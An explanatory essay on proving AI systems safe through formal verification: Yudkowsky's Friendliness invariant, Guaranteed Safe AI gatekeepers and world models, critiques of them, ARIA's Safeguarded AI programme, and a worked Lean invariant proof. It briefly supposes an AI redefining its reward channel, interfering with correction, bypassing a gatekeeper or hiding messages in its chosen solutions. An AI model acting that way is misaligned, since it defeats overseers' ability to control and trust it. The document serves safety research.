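# Proving that an AI's starting design is safe: specification, computer-checked proof and the hardware assumption

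## What a proof about an AI's starting state would say

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or computer chip does what its designers require. Chip makers apply it to processor designs because they can't easily fix a mistake once the chips have shipped. In 2005 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), proposed doing the same for an AI able to rewrite its own code. Before switching the AI on, its builders would prove that if the chip works as its designers describe, the AI will always try to act for the good of humanity. Nobody has proved such a theorem about any AI. But engineers and mathematicians have done several parts of the work on simpler systems, so we can say fairly exactly what the theorem would have to contain and what it would leave open.

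### The basic terms

Yudkowsky calls the property Friendliness, capitalized to distinguish it from ordinary amiability. A Friendly AI is one that reliably acts for the good of humanity. Yudkowsky had already written a book-length treatment of the subject, *Creating Friendly AI*.

An AI's starting state is the code and data it has when it first runs, before it has learned anything or changed itself. It is the last version of the system that the builders fully determine, so it is the natural subject for a proof.

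A much simpler program can illustrate the other terms. Suppose a firm uses a program to buy office supplies from an account and wants it never to spend more than 1,000 dollars in total. The program's starting state is its code plus a counter set to zero. Before each payment, the code calculates the sum of the counter and the price. If the sum exceeds 1,000, the program refuses the purchase. Otherwise, it pays and stores the sum as the new counter value.

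A specification is a statement, in a formal language with fixed grammar and meaning, of what a system must or must not do. For the purchasing agent, it might require that for every sequence of purchase requests, and after any number of steps, the payments made so far add up to at most 1,000. A formal proof of this statement is a derivation in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. It includes even the steps that mathematicians writing for each other skip because a trained reader can fill them in. This makes it long and tedious to read, but it also allows a program, called a proof checker, to check it. The checker compares each line with the rules and accepts or rejects the whole proof. The verdict does not depend on who or what wrote the proof.

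### The conditional theorem of 2005

Yudkowsky (2005) made the proposal in *Technical definitions of FAI* (Friendly AI), posted to a mailing list on 21 January 2005. A good technical model puts nearly all of its probability on a small set of outcomes. To be assured of Friendliness, one would need an accurate model of the AI that put essentially all of its probability on Friendly outcomes, given the starting code, the starting data and chips that behave as their designer described. He proposed writing this model down explicitly and having the AI verify its own code against it.

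This led him to define friendliness, for the purposes of proof, as an invariant that a "recursively self-improving optimizer" can be proved to obey. An invariant is a condition that holds in the starting state and that every later step preserves. The optimizer is a system that pursues a goal and keeps redesigning itself to pursue it better, with each version building the next.

In *Knowability of FAI*, a page from the same period, Yudkowsky put the theorem most simply as the claim that if the transistors in the chip behave as they should, the AI running on it will always try to be Friendly. He acknowledged that this condition could fail. Cosmic rays could in principle strike every transistor at exactly the wrong moment and overwrite the program with a malevolent one, and no theorem rules this out. The word "try" also limits the theorem to how the AI selects its actions, not what those actions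 bring about. Even with that limit, someone would have to define "try to be Friendly" completely, including how the AI builds a model of the world from experience, how it picks out the things in that model that its goals concern, and how it then chooses.

The mailing-list post ends by dividing the work into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants such that one can prove that a self-improving optimizer stays within them.
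2. Given one such invariant, design an optimizer that proves of itself that it follows the invariant. (The proof may rest on an assumption, for instance that ordinary arithmetic is consistent.)
3. Find a framework and a procedure, themselves open to formal checking, for turning a human intention into an invariant.
4. Intend something good.

Eight months earlier, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had listed three problems: keeping a well-specified invariant fixed while a goal system modifies itself, choosing something nice to do with the AI, and designing a framework for invariants that does not automatically wipe out the human species. He called the first relatively straightforward in theory and the third the hard part. One example he gave of the third was an AI whose invariant is a reward button that people press when the AI pleases them. It might fill the solar system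 with ever larger numerical representations of reward.

The 2005 post has a more careful version of this case. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximises the reward it receives. Someone might build a self-improving version of it and prove that it always keeps to the invariant "maximise the reward channel". The machine could then redefine the channel as a counter inside itself, which it can raise at will, and this would still fit the formal definition of "reward channel". The theorem would still be true, but it would be useless to its builders. This is why Yudkowsky gives the third problem so much attention in the post. He wanted the AI to examine the whole process that led to its creation, including its programmers, and report anything a human being would call a mistake. He did not expect near-certainty for this part, and mentioned 90% as the sort of probability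 he would accept.

His ranking of the problems has only partly held up. The one he called straightforward turned out to contain a logical obstacle. He and several colleagues worked on it in 2012 and 2013 but did not solve the version for agents that reason with probabilities.

### Why testing would not be enough

A test settles one case. The purchasing agent's specification concerns every sequence of requests, of any length, and Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, spell out why no number of tests adds up to it. Write $\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$ for "program $P$, run on input $x$ for $s$ steps, has violated the specification". Anyone can check a single instance of this by running the program for $s$ steps. The safety of $P$ is then the statement

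$$\forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\,\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s),$$

or in words: no input and no number of steps produces a violation. Logicians call a statement of this form Π₁. Its denial, that some input does produce a violation, is Σ₁, and a single example establishes it. An attacker who finds one bad input is therefore done, while a defender with a million passed tests has established a million facts and still lacks the one that matters. It does not help much that real computers are finite. A machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so in principle one could list them all, but for billions of bits nobody can.

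A finite proof can cover all the cases without checking each one. The usual method, as Kang and Kim describe it, is to find an invariant and prove that it holds in every initial state, that every step of the program preserves it, and that it rules out a violation. For the purchasing agent, the invariant is "the counter equals the total paid, and is at most 1,000". It holds at the start because the counter and the total are both zero. Refusing a purchase changes neither. When the agent pays, both rise by the same amount, and the code has already checked that this will not take them past 1,000. As long as the invariant holds, the firm has not overspent. By induction on the number of steps, the limit holds for every possible history of requests, however long.

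Alan Turing's work on undecidability implies that no procedure can sort all programs correctly into safe and unsafe ones. This is a common objection to proving an AI's starting design safe, but it does not rule out a proof for a particular program, just as mathematicians can prove theorems without a universal method for recognising them. Some safe programs do have no proof in a given theory. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should build a system so that its proof exists before deployment, rather than expect to find one afterwards for whatever they happened to build.

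All of that applies to any critical software. Yudkowsky had a further reason, which comes from self-modification. Suppose that each time an AI rewrites part of itself there is a chance $p$ that the change corrupts its goals, and that these chances are independent. After $n$ changes, the probability of at least one corruption is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

If each change has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a corruption, which would be an excellent record for ordinary software, then over a billion changes $np$ is 1 and the probability of at least one corruption is about 63%. After ten billion changes it is above 99.99%. To keep the probability near 1% over a billion changes, $p$ would have to be about one in a hundred billion. Showing this by testing, at the usual 95% confidence, would require about 300 billion trial modifications without a failure.

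Formal proofs fail differently. In the post announcing Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that proofs are as strong as their axioms and, if the axioms are true, carry no significant independent chance of failure at each step. If there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the axioms, the chance of trouble stays at 1% whether the AI relies on them once or a billion times. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* includes in a note his September 2005 remark that, if the system of axioms is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. This holds only for proofs that a machine checks. A person reading ten thousand steps could miss an error at each one, so the risk grows with the length of the proof.

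How worrying the 63% figure is depends on the formula's assumptions. An AI that altered its goal-related code only a hundred times, at the same error rate, would run a risk of one in ten million. The formula also assumes that a single corruption is permanent. If another part of the system reliably detected and reversed bad changes, $p$ would be the chance of an uncorrected corruption, which might be far smaller (though a corrupted AI might also interfere with the correction). Yudkowsky applied the argument only to changes that could be catastrophic, such as those to code that represents or interprets the goals, and to early stages of development, when the changes happen inside the highly deterministic environment of a chip. Proof does not reduce the uncertainty in what an AI learns about the outside world.

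### More confidence, without certainty

A proof that an AI is Friendly would not guarantee that nothing will go wrong, though talk of such proofs suggests this to many people. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, made this point in October 2013 by comparison with cryptography, where the phrase "provable security" has caused the same confusion for decades.

In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone able to break his encryption system could also factor large numbers efficiently. People called the system provably secure, but the proof shows only that breaking it is at least as hard as factoring, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest then pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen, which the security requirements hadn't covered. Security requirements usually leave out the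 physical computer too, although its power consumption or radiation can give an attacker enough information to break the system. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a security proof, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed how to break it easily. The four-page proof of one of the theorems contained an undetected error.

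Muehlhauser applied two of these lessons to Friendly AI. Nobody can be completely certain that a formal specification of Friendliness captures everything people care about, or that the reasoning contains no mistake. He thought the first problem was much worse for Friendliness than for security, because specifying Friendliness takes a lot of philosophy, and humans have a poor record at philosophy. He saw proof as a complement to testing, meant to give more confidence than one could otherwise have, other things being equal. He did not expect anyone to verify an entire AI, and thought that perhaps only the top layer of control would have a form that allows proof.

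The same statement sums up MIRI's message more sharply: with a proof the AI might work, and without one it definitely won't. The second half is a far stronger claim than the examples from cryptography support, since they show only that proofs can fail. The claim that an unproved system must fail depends on the argument about accumulating corruption, including its assumptions about how many changes there are and whether anything can undo them.

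The misreading was partly understandable, because Yudkowsky had written in 2008 of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase, as a note added in 2014 acknowledges. In MIRI's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that when he called alignment lethally difficult, he was not asking for "provable" alignment or absolute certainty. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares write that they do not demand a mathematical proof that things will go well. They think that standard is impossible to meet in real life, and they point out that physical transistors are not mathematically perfect. By then, however, Tegmark and Omohundro had called for AI systems with proofs of safety in *Provably safe systems* (2023), which listed theorem proving among the things language models could already do.

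### What any such proof takes for granted

When a machine checks the proof, Muehlhauser's two sources of doubt become four. Kang and Kim argue that an accepted proof of safety guarantees a safe deployed system only if the checker is sound, the theory behind it is consistent, the definitions are adequate, and the mathematical model matches the system that runs. The proof depends on these conditions but does not establish any of them.

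A checker is sound if it accepts only genuine proofs. A sound checker would have rejected the four faulty pages of 2007 if someone had written them out formally. But a checker is a program and can have bugs, as users of Lean, a leading checker, learned again in 2026. Calling a checker sound means that no input can make it accept a false proof, which is the same kind of claim as calling any other program safe.

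Consistency means that the axioms and rules never lead to a contradiction. If a theory is consistent, any specification of the form "a violation never happens" that it proves is true, even if not everything else it proves is true. Suppose the theory proved that the purchasing agent never overspends, but this were false. Then some particular list of requests would lead to overspending after some particular number of steps. Any theory with basic arithmetic can prove that such a run occurs by tracing it step by step. The theory would then prove both that the agent never overspends and that it does, which is a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove it, but then the stronger theory's consistency has to be assumed. Some assumption therefore always remains unproved, but it is the same one for every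 proof in the theory, and logicians have been probing such assumptions for a century.

The other two conditions, adequate definitions and an adequate model, are not mathematical statements. Definitions are adequate if the formal statement means what people wanted. If the firm's specification counts only one-off payments and the agent signs up for a subscription that renews every month, the firm still overspends even though the proof is valid. The adequacy of the model concerns what each symbol stands for in the system that actually runs. Kang and Kim call this link between model and world the schema. In the proof, one payment instruction means one charge to the account. If the bank's software resends an instruction after a timeout and charges twice, the agent exceeds its limit in practice but not in the model. No derivation inside the theory can reveal this mismatch, so someone has to compare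 the model with the deployed machine. An adversary may be making the same comparison.

Yudkowsky's "provided that the transistors behave" is one part of this last condition, and his third problem, turning an intention into an invariant, requires adequate definitions. Kang and Kim hold that different proofs can share everything except the schema. This is right for mathematics, since thousands of theorems use the same definition of a prime number, and it may hold for common security properties. It helps little with Friendliness, because no library contains a definition of the good of humanity that earlier users have tried out and corrected. Kang and Kim also assume that any violation shows up at a definite point in a run, where a program can recognise it, as overspending does. To check "Always try to be Friendly", a program would have to tell, using only what is inside the machine, whether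 each of the AI's choices was an honest attempt.

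## Deciding whether to prove something about the machine or about the world

A theorem about an AI's starting state can concern events inside the computer, such as how the AI forms beliefs and picks actions, or the effects of those actions in the world. The builders have to choose before they write anything down, because the two kinds of theorem need different definitions and fail in different ways. Yudkowsky's conditional theorem, which uses the words "always try", concerns events inside the computer. The best-known proposals since 2023 mostly aim to prove something about effects in the world.

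### What each kind of theorem leaves unproved

The purchasing agent is too simple to show the difference, because it only adds up its own payments. Suppose the firm replaces it with one that reads the bank statements, uses them to estimate how much the firm has spent, and decides what to buy. A theorem about the inside of this agent has to define how the agent turns statements into an estimate, which quantity in its model stands for the firm's spending, and how it chooses purchases from that estimate. With these definitions, one might prove that the agent never makes a purchase that would, by its own estimate, take spending past 1,000 dollars.

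Now suppose a statement arrives late, so the agent estimates that the firm has spent 900 dollars when it has actually spent 980. The agent buys something for 50, which brings the total to 1,030. The theorem is still true, because the agent did try but was wrong about how much the firm had spent. An AI that provably tries to be Friendly could make the same kind of mistake on a larger scale, for instance by giving everyone a medicine that it had good reason to think was harmless.

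A theorem about outcomes would state that the bank never charges the firm more than 1,000 dollars. Proving it requires a world model, a mathematical description of the agent's surroundings that gives the possible effects of each action. If the world model allows for late statements, the proof succeeds only for an agent that leaves a margin for them. If the model has every statement arriving immediately, the proof also succeeds for the careless agent, and the firm overspends as before. But the false premise is at least written down, so an accountant might have spotted it.

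One advantage of proving something about the machine is that the theorem assumes nothing about the agent's surroundings, so it holds even in situations that nobody foresaw. That matters for an AI that will learn far more about the world than its builders know, since they can't write its world model in advance. The drawback is that somebody has to locate the AI's beliefs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the fullest account of proving safety in terms of outcomes, consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Proving that its advice is never harmful takes a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful can depend on many kinds of facts. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from the system, which is difficult when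 its workings are opaque.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world may often be easier to describe than a mind that copes with it. The rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well, and the axioms of Euclidean geometry are much easier to write down than a program that proves theorems from them well. Both examples favor proving something about outcomes, though, because people wrote the rules and axioms, and nobody has a comparable set of rules for the human cell. Dalrymple and colleagues leave whether the world is easier to describe as an empirical question, to settle domain by domain.

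### How the outcome route produces a number

Their scheme adds three components to the AI. The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns what may happen next. The safety specification gives each pairing of an AI's policy with a world model a value between 0 and 1, for example the probability of harm. The verifier calculates that value or puts bounds on it. Write $S$ for the states of the world, $A$ for the actions and $O$ for what the AI can observe. $\Delta(X)$ stands for the probability distributions over $X$, and $\mathcal P(X)$ for the subsets of $X$. Then the world model $m$, the specification $\psi$ and the verifier $V_\psi$ have the forms

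$$m: S\times A\to\mathcal P(\Delta(O\times S)),\qquad \psi:\Pi\times M\to[0,1],\qquad V_\psi:\Pi\times M\to\mathcal P([0,1]).$$

Here $M$ is the set of world models and $\Pi$ the set of policies. A policy is a rule that selects the next action, possibly at random, given everything the AI has observed and done so far. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's answer falls within a permitted range. The paper proposes that society would ideally set this range by public deliberation.

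The world model returns a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, so the modeller can admit ignorance. If nobody knows how likely a person is to do something, the model can list the possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for every one.

In the earlier example, the bank sometimes charges a payment twice. The firm believes the chance of this is between zero and one in 10,000 for each payment, so its world model contains every probability in that range. The agent makes at most 40 payments, adding up to no more than 1,000 dollars, so the firm can overspend only if the bank duplicates at least one of them. The chance of that is at most 40 × 1/10,000, or 0.4%, and the verifier returns the interval from 0 to 0.004. If the firm tolerates a risk of 1%, the agent passes.

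This is a sound bound, meaning that, according to the model, the true probability is no higher. The definition also allows weaker verifiers, including some whose estimate would settle on the right answer if they ran forever. For a strong guarantee, the paper calls for at least a known limit on how far off the estimate could be after a finite time.

Either way, the number applies only to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for carrying it over to the world. If an agent provably satisfies its specification in the model for $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, then the specification holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a thousand and 40 payments, that is about 96%. The firm should therefore add nearly 4% for errors in the model to the 0.4% that the verifier found, which puts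 the agent over the 1% limit. Over 1,000 steps, the probability that the specification holds falls to 37%. The same formula describes accumulating corruption in a self-modifying AI, but here formal proof can't reduce the error rate, and somebody has to estimate $\varepsilon$ from experience.

One remedy is to keep $n$ small. The operators can deploy the AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode. They can also run a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicted, and keep a simpler backup system ready. In one such design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover the situation over the next couple of steps, rather than that the advanced system will stay safe indefinitely.

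This approach doesn't require anyone to understand the AI. The verifier stands between the AI and the world as a "gatekeeper" and lets an output through only if it passes the check. In the terms of the 2005 proposal, the gatekeeper's starting state then needs the proof, and the AI behind it can learn and change freely. The guarantee lapses if the AI finds a way to act on the world that bypasses the gatekeeper.

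### Hardware that refuses unproved code

Tegmark and Omohundro, who also co-wrote that paper, had proposed a broader arrangement a year earlier in *Provably safe systems*. They start from proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in his 1998 thesis. Under this scheme, a program arrives with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program.

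Tegmark and Omohundro then extended the idea to machines. Chips would run only programs that have a valid proof. Drones, factories and laboratory equipment would contain secure hardware that checks each action against a formal rule before carrying it out (a "provable contract"), and further contracts would control changes to the rules, for instance by requiring a vote. AI would help discover the algorithms and write the proofs, while humans kept control of the specifications. They expected that most of the programs finally deployed would not be neural networks, whose workings they considered too messy to verify. They wanted a global industry standard, so that sufficiently powerful hardware anywhere would enforce the checks.

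They illustrate the plan with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under the plan, the design AI, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each operate only if given a proof of safety. Some of these proofs would be about machines, since a chip can check a certificate without any medical information. But the design AI would have to prove that its molecules are safe for humans, which is a claim about the world, and critics focused on that proof.

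### Whether anyone can model the physical world well enough

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, pointed out that no engineered system in the physical world comes with a guarantee of this kind. Such proofs would be worth a great deal of money, so if they were remotely practical we should already be able to name several. He contrasts them with the verification done for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its developers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail through bugs of its own, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so even perfect verification of the software would leave about four-fifths of the risk in place.

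Dickson's main example is DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested an AI able to verify, for a given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together over a period of years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single cell, which the researchers had chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from data about a real body, and in 2024 Google scientists finished a multi-year effort to map one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Viruses are also not the only danger, since someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells.

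In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, said that proving synthesised DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't yet know what much of our own RNA does. He also objects to the general approach of proving claims about outcomes in the world. He argues that anyone who writes a proof relative to a world model still has to convince everyone that the model matches reality, and might do better to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

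*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, collects these objections and answers them. Ammann argues that Dickson demands a precise model where a cautious one will do. If every temperature below 50 degrees is safe, for example, a model can correctly put the temperature below 50 without giving the exact figure. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, which means it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps some things that can't. For a virus, she would pair each protein it codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair can, the virus can't infect anyone, whatever goes on in the rest of the body. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.

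This answers the argument from initial conditions and shows that a guarantee need not involve simulating a whole body. But it falls well short of a guarantee about DNA, because a sequence inserted with CRISPR needs no viral protein to enter the cell. The specification that Dickson was attacking also covers toxic chemicals. More generally, a model that allows anything to happen is sound, but nothing useful follows from it. The modeller has to rule out enough possibilities to prove something without ruling out a real one, and nobody has shown that this can be done for biology. Ammann concedes that the wider system of biological defence she would build on this test is too hard for current capabilities. In a comment below her post, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that such models are feasible "risible".

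Omohundro gave a different answer in the same discussion. He wrote that he and Tegmark weren't proposing an automatic way to determine which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of allowed sequences, and the proof would have to show only that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. That is far easier to prove, and Dickson's trillions of cells have no bearing on it. But the theorem is only about the machine, and the board would have to judge whether the listed sequences are harmless. *Provably safe systems* had asked for more, at least of the design AI. So on DNA the critics were right about outcomes, though a proof about the machine would still be useful.

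Two of Dickson's other complaints got better answers. He thought his opponents were promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on a British programme in this field, replied that the specification may include a probability of harm. That is correct for the 2024 paper, although Tegmark and Omohundro had called their own plan the only hope for a "guaranteed solution" to the control problem. Dickson also asked how a customer could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann would tie the proof to the machine cryptographically. This works if one can trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware, which she still listed as an open challenge in 2026.

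### Whether anyone would use it

Hatfield-Dodds raised two objections unrelated to biology. The first is that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, but reply that their proofs are about the world model and the gatekeeper. That fully answers the objection for the outcome route, but the objection still applies to anyone who wants to prove a theorem about the inside of a trained neural network.

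His second point is that developers who restrict themselves to explicit, verifiable software will lose to competitors who use machine learning wherever it works better. Building AI only as a tool that answers questions is also unstable, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and carrying out the answer automatically.

Omohundro responded that nobody has to give up machine learning. The AI can use any method to find a solution, as long as it also delivers a proof that the solution meets the specification. But this works only for problems that someone can specify formally. Ammann thinks the approach suits electricity grids and supply chains but isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. She also worries that a clever AI could hide a message or a trap in its choice among several acceptable solutions.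 She proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one, which leaves the AI a single bit of influence, the choice to answer or decline. One commenter asked how much economically valuable work would fit such restrictions, but neither Ammann's post nor Omohundro's comment gives an estimate.

Omohundro's answer to the instability of tools is to protect infrastructure everywhere, so that a rogue agent could do little with it. He acknowledges that models small enough to run on a phone may already be powerful enough to cause harm. His answer therefore depends on nearly universal adoption, and Hatfield-Dodds argued that the approach wouldn't be competitive enough to be adopted that widely.

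Hatfield-Dodds also called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. He added that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if its builders really had a guarantee. This is unfair, since the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor tests that model. Another commenter thought "vaporware" was premature because the paper was less than a year old and several projects that would test the approach were already under way.

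### What ARIA's programme has produced

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was paying for many of those projects. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) proposed using frontier AI to help people build a gatekeeper that could work out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions. One part of the programme would develop the mathematical tools, another would spend £18 million on machine learning, and a third would test the result on problems such as running energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA also hoped success would persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

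ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025, just before the application deadline. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million went to the tools. ARIA then also dropped the planned second round of physical-world applications because, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, events had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A safer channel to powerful AI protects people much less when anyone can use the AI without it.

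Ammann took over as director and wrote a new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026). In it, she writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and she turns the programme towards making society more resilient. She doesn't mention Hatfield-Dodds, but she partly concedes his point about competition.

In a further, much smaller reorganisation in August 2026, ARIA moved the research area that Dalrymple had set out in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) into a broader one named Trust Everything, Everywhere. The remit continued in full, and no active funding changed.

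The results so far are mostly models and tools. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now developing applications with industrial partners. In *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the University of Oxford announced a project to give quantitative guarantees for AI that manages business processes, using an existing tool for verifying probabilistic models. Both projects are in the sort of well-understood setting that Ammann had recommended. ARIA has not reported a deployed AI system with a finished guarantee about outcomes.

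The programme's new money is going instead to theorems about machines, with specifications that engineers largely know how to write. ARIA has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. In its current call under *Safeguarded AI*, it asks for working software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, under clearly stated assumptions about the attacker, and a separate team will try to break each system. Dalrymple's favourite for a first demonstration was of the same kind, a verified firewall for the internet links that now carry control signals to power grids and water systems. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann has left open whether there will be another round of applications before then.

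## Writing the safety property so that a computer can check it

A proof checker works only with mathematical objects, so the builders first have to describe the system as one, whichever kind of theorem they choose. They usually use a state machine, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of inputs, and a step relation. The step relation lists the states that can follow a given state when a given input arrives. For a computer, a state is the complete content of its memory at one moment. The step relation may allow several next states, so it can represent random choices or processes whose relative speed nobody controls.

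### What counts as a safety property

Running the machine produces a sequence of states. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) call this sequence an execution. If the program stops, they treat its last state as repeating forever, so that every execution is infinite. A property is a set of executions, and a program has the property if every execution it can produce belongs to the set.

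Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. He was studying programs in which several processes run at once, and their steps can interleave in too many orders to test them all.

Alpern and Schneider made the definition of safety exact. Let $\sigma$ be an execution, $\sigma_i$ its first $i$ states, and $\beta$ any infinite continuation. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every $\sigma$,

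$$\sigma\notin P\;\Rightarrow\;\exists i\;\forall\beta\;\;\sigma_i\beta\notin P.$$

If an execution violates a safety property, it does so at a specific moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. "The payments never add up to more than 1,000 dollars" is a safety property, because no later payment can undo an overspend. "The agent eventually buys everything the firm has approved" is a liveness property, because a purchase that has waited a year may still go through tomorrow.

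Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Builders usually need both, because a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. The purchasing agent, for example, could stay within its limit by refusing every request. To rule that out, the firm has to add a liveness property. This requires a different kind of proof, which typically shows that some quantity keeps shrinking until the required event occurs. A bound on the probability of harm, like the one Dalrymple and colleagues want, is neither a safety nor a liveness property, because it concerns all the executions together and no single execution can violate it.

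Any violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps. If a program can recognise a violation, the property therefore fits the form that Kang and Kim use: for every input and every number of steps, no violation occurs.

### A spending limit worked out in full

The original purchasing agent checked a price and paid it in one move. Suppose the firm now separates approval from payment. It counts in units of 100 dollars, so the limit is 10. The agent's state has three parts: the amount used so far, $u$; the cost of the current proposal, $c$, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3; and a flag, "approved". At the start $u$ and $c$ are 0 and the flag is false. The agent accepts three inputs:

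- **Propose** $k$ sets $c$ to $k$ and clears the flag.
- **Approve** sets the flag if $u+c\le 10$, and otherwise does nothing.
- **Execute** adds $c$ to $u$ and clears the flag if the flag is set, and otherwise does nothing.

The firm wants to prove that $u\le 10$ always holds. A proof by invariant has to find a condition $I$ on states that meets three obligations, where $s_0$ is the starting state and $s\to s'$ means that some input takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$:

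$$I(s_0),\qquad I(s)\wedge (s\to s')\Rightarrow I(s'),\qquad I(s)\Rightarrow u\le 10.$$

The condition $u\le 10$ is true at every point of every execution, but we can't prove this by using $u\le 10$ itself as $I$, because it leaves out what the flag is supposed to mean. It holds at the start and rules out overspending, but it fails the second obligation. The state with $u=9$, $c=3$ and the flag set satisfies $u\le 10$, and executing the purchase takes $u$ to 12. The agent can never reach this state, because approval would have required $9+3\le 10$.

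The repair is to put that in:

$$I(s):\quad u\le 10\;\text{ and }\;(\text{approved}\Rightarrow u+c\le 10).$$

At the start $u$ is 0 and the flag is false, so both halves hold. Proposing doesn't change $u$, and it clears the flag, which makes the second half true. Approving doesn't change $u$ either, and it sets the flag only if $u+c\le 10$. Executing changes something only if the flag is set. In that case the new value of $u$ is $u+c$, which is at most 10 by the second half, and the flag becomes false again, so both halves still hold.

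For a machine this small, a computer could also list every state. With $u$ between 0 and 10, there are 88 states, and the agent can reach all except the six in which the flag is set although $u+c$ exceeds 10. But the proof does not depend on $c$ being at most 3, and it would work unchanged with a limit of ten million and proposals of any size, whereas listing the states would then take far longer.

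The proof relies on "propose" clearing the flag, a step that a programmer could easily forget. Without that step, when $u$ is 9, someone could propose a cost of 0, get it approved, replace it with a cost of 3 and execute, which would take $u$ to 12. Anyone attempting the proof would get stuck on the case for "propose" and so find the missing line.

In the notation of the proof checker Lean, the definitions and the theorem look roughly like this:

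```lean
structure State where
  u : Nat              -- amount used so far
  c : Nat              -- cost of the current proposal
  approved : Bool

def start : State := { u := 0, c := 0, approved := false }

inductive Input
  | propose (k : Fin 4)     -- k is 0, 1, 2 or 3
  | approve
  | execute

def step (s : State) : Input → State
  | .propose k => { s with c := k.val, approved := false }
  | .approve   => if s.u + s.c ≤ 10 then { s with approved := true } else s
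  | .execute   => if s.approved then
                    { s with u := s.u + s.c, approved := false } else s

theorem within_limit (inputs : List Input) :
    (inputs.foldl step start).u ≤ 10
```

The expression `inputs.foldl step start` feeds a list of inputs to the agent one at a time, beginning from the starting state. The list can have any length and any order, so the theorem covers every input and every number of steps. The invariant doesn't appear in the theorem's statement because it belongs to the proof. A reader can learn what the theorem claims without reading the proof, but has to read every definition.

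### When several agents share one budget

Lamport's main example was a program in which one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. He wanted to prove that the number of messages always stays between zero and the buffer's capacity. The first process checks that there is room, inserts a message and then updates its counter, so for a moment the counter is one message behind. Lamport therefore attached a separate condition to each point in each process. Just after the check, for instance, part of the condition is that the buffer still has room. He then had to prove that no step of the other process could make any of these conditions false. The other process can't make the buffer run out of room, because it only removes messages.

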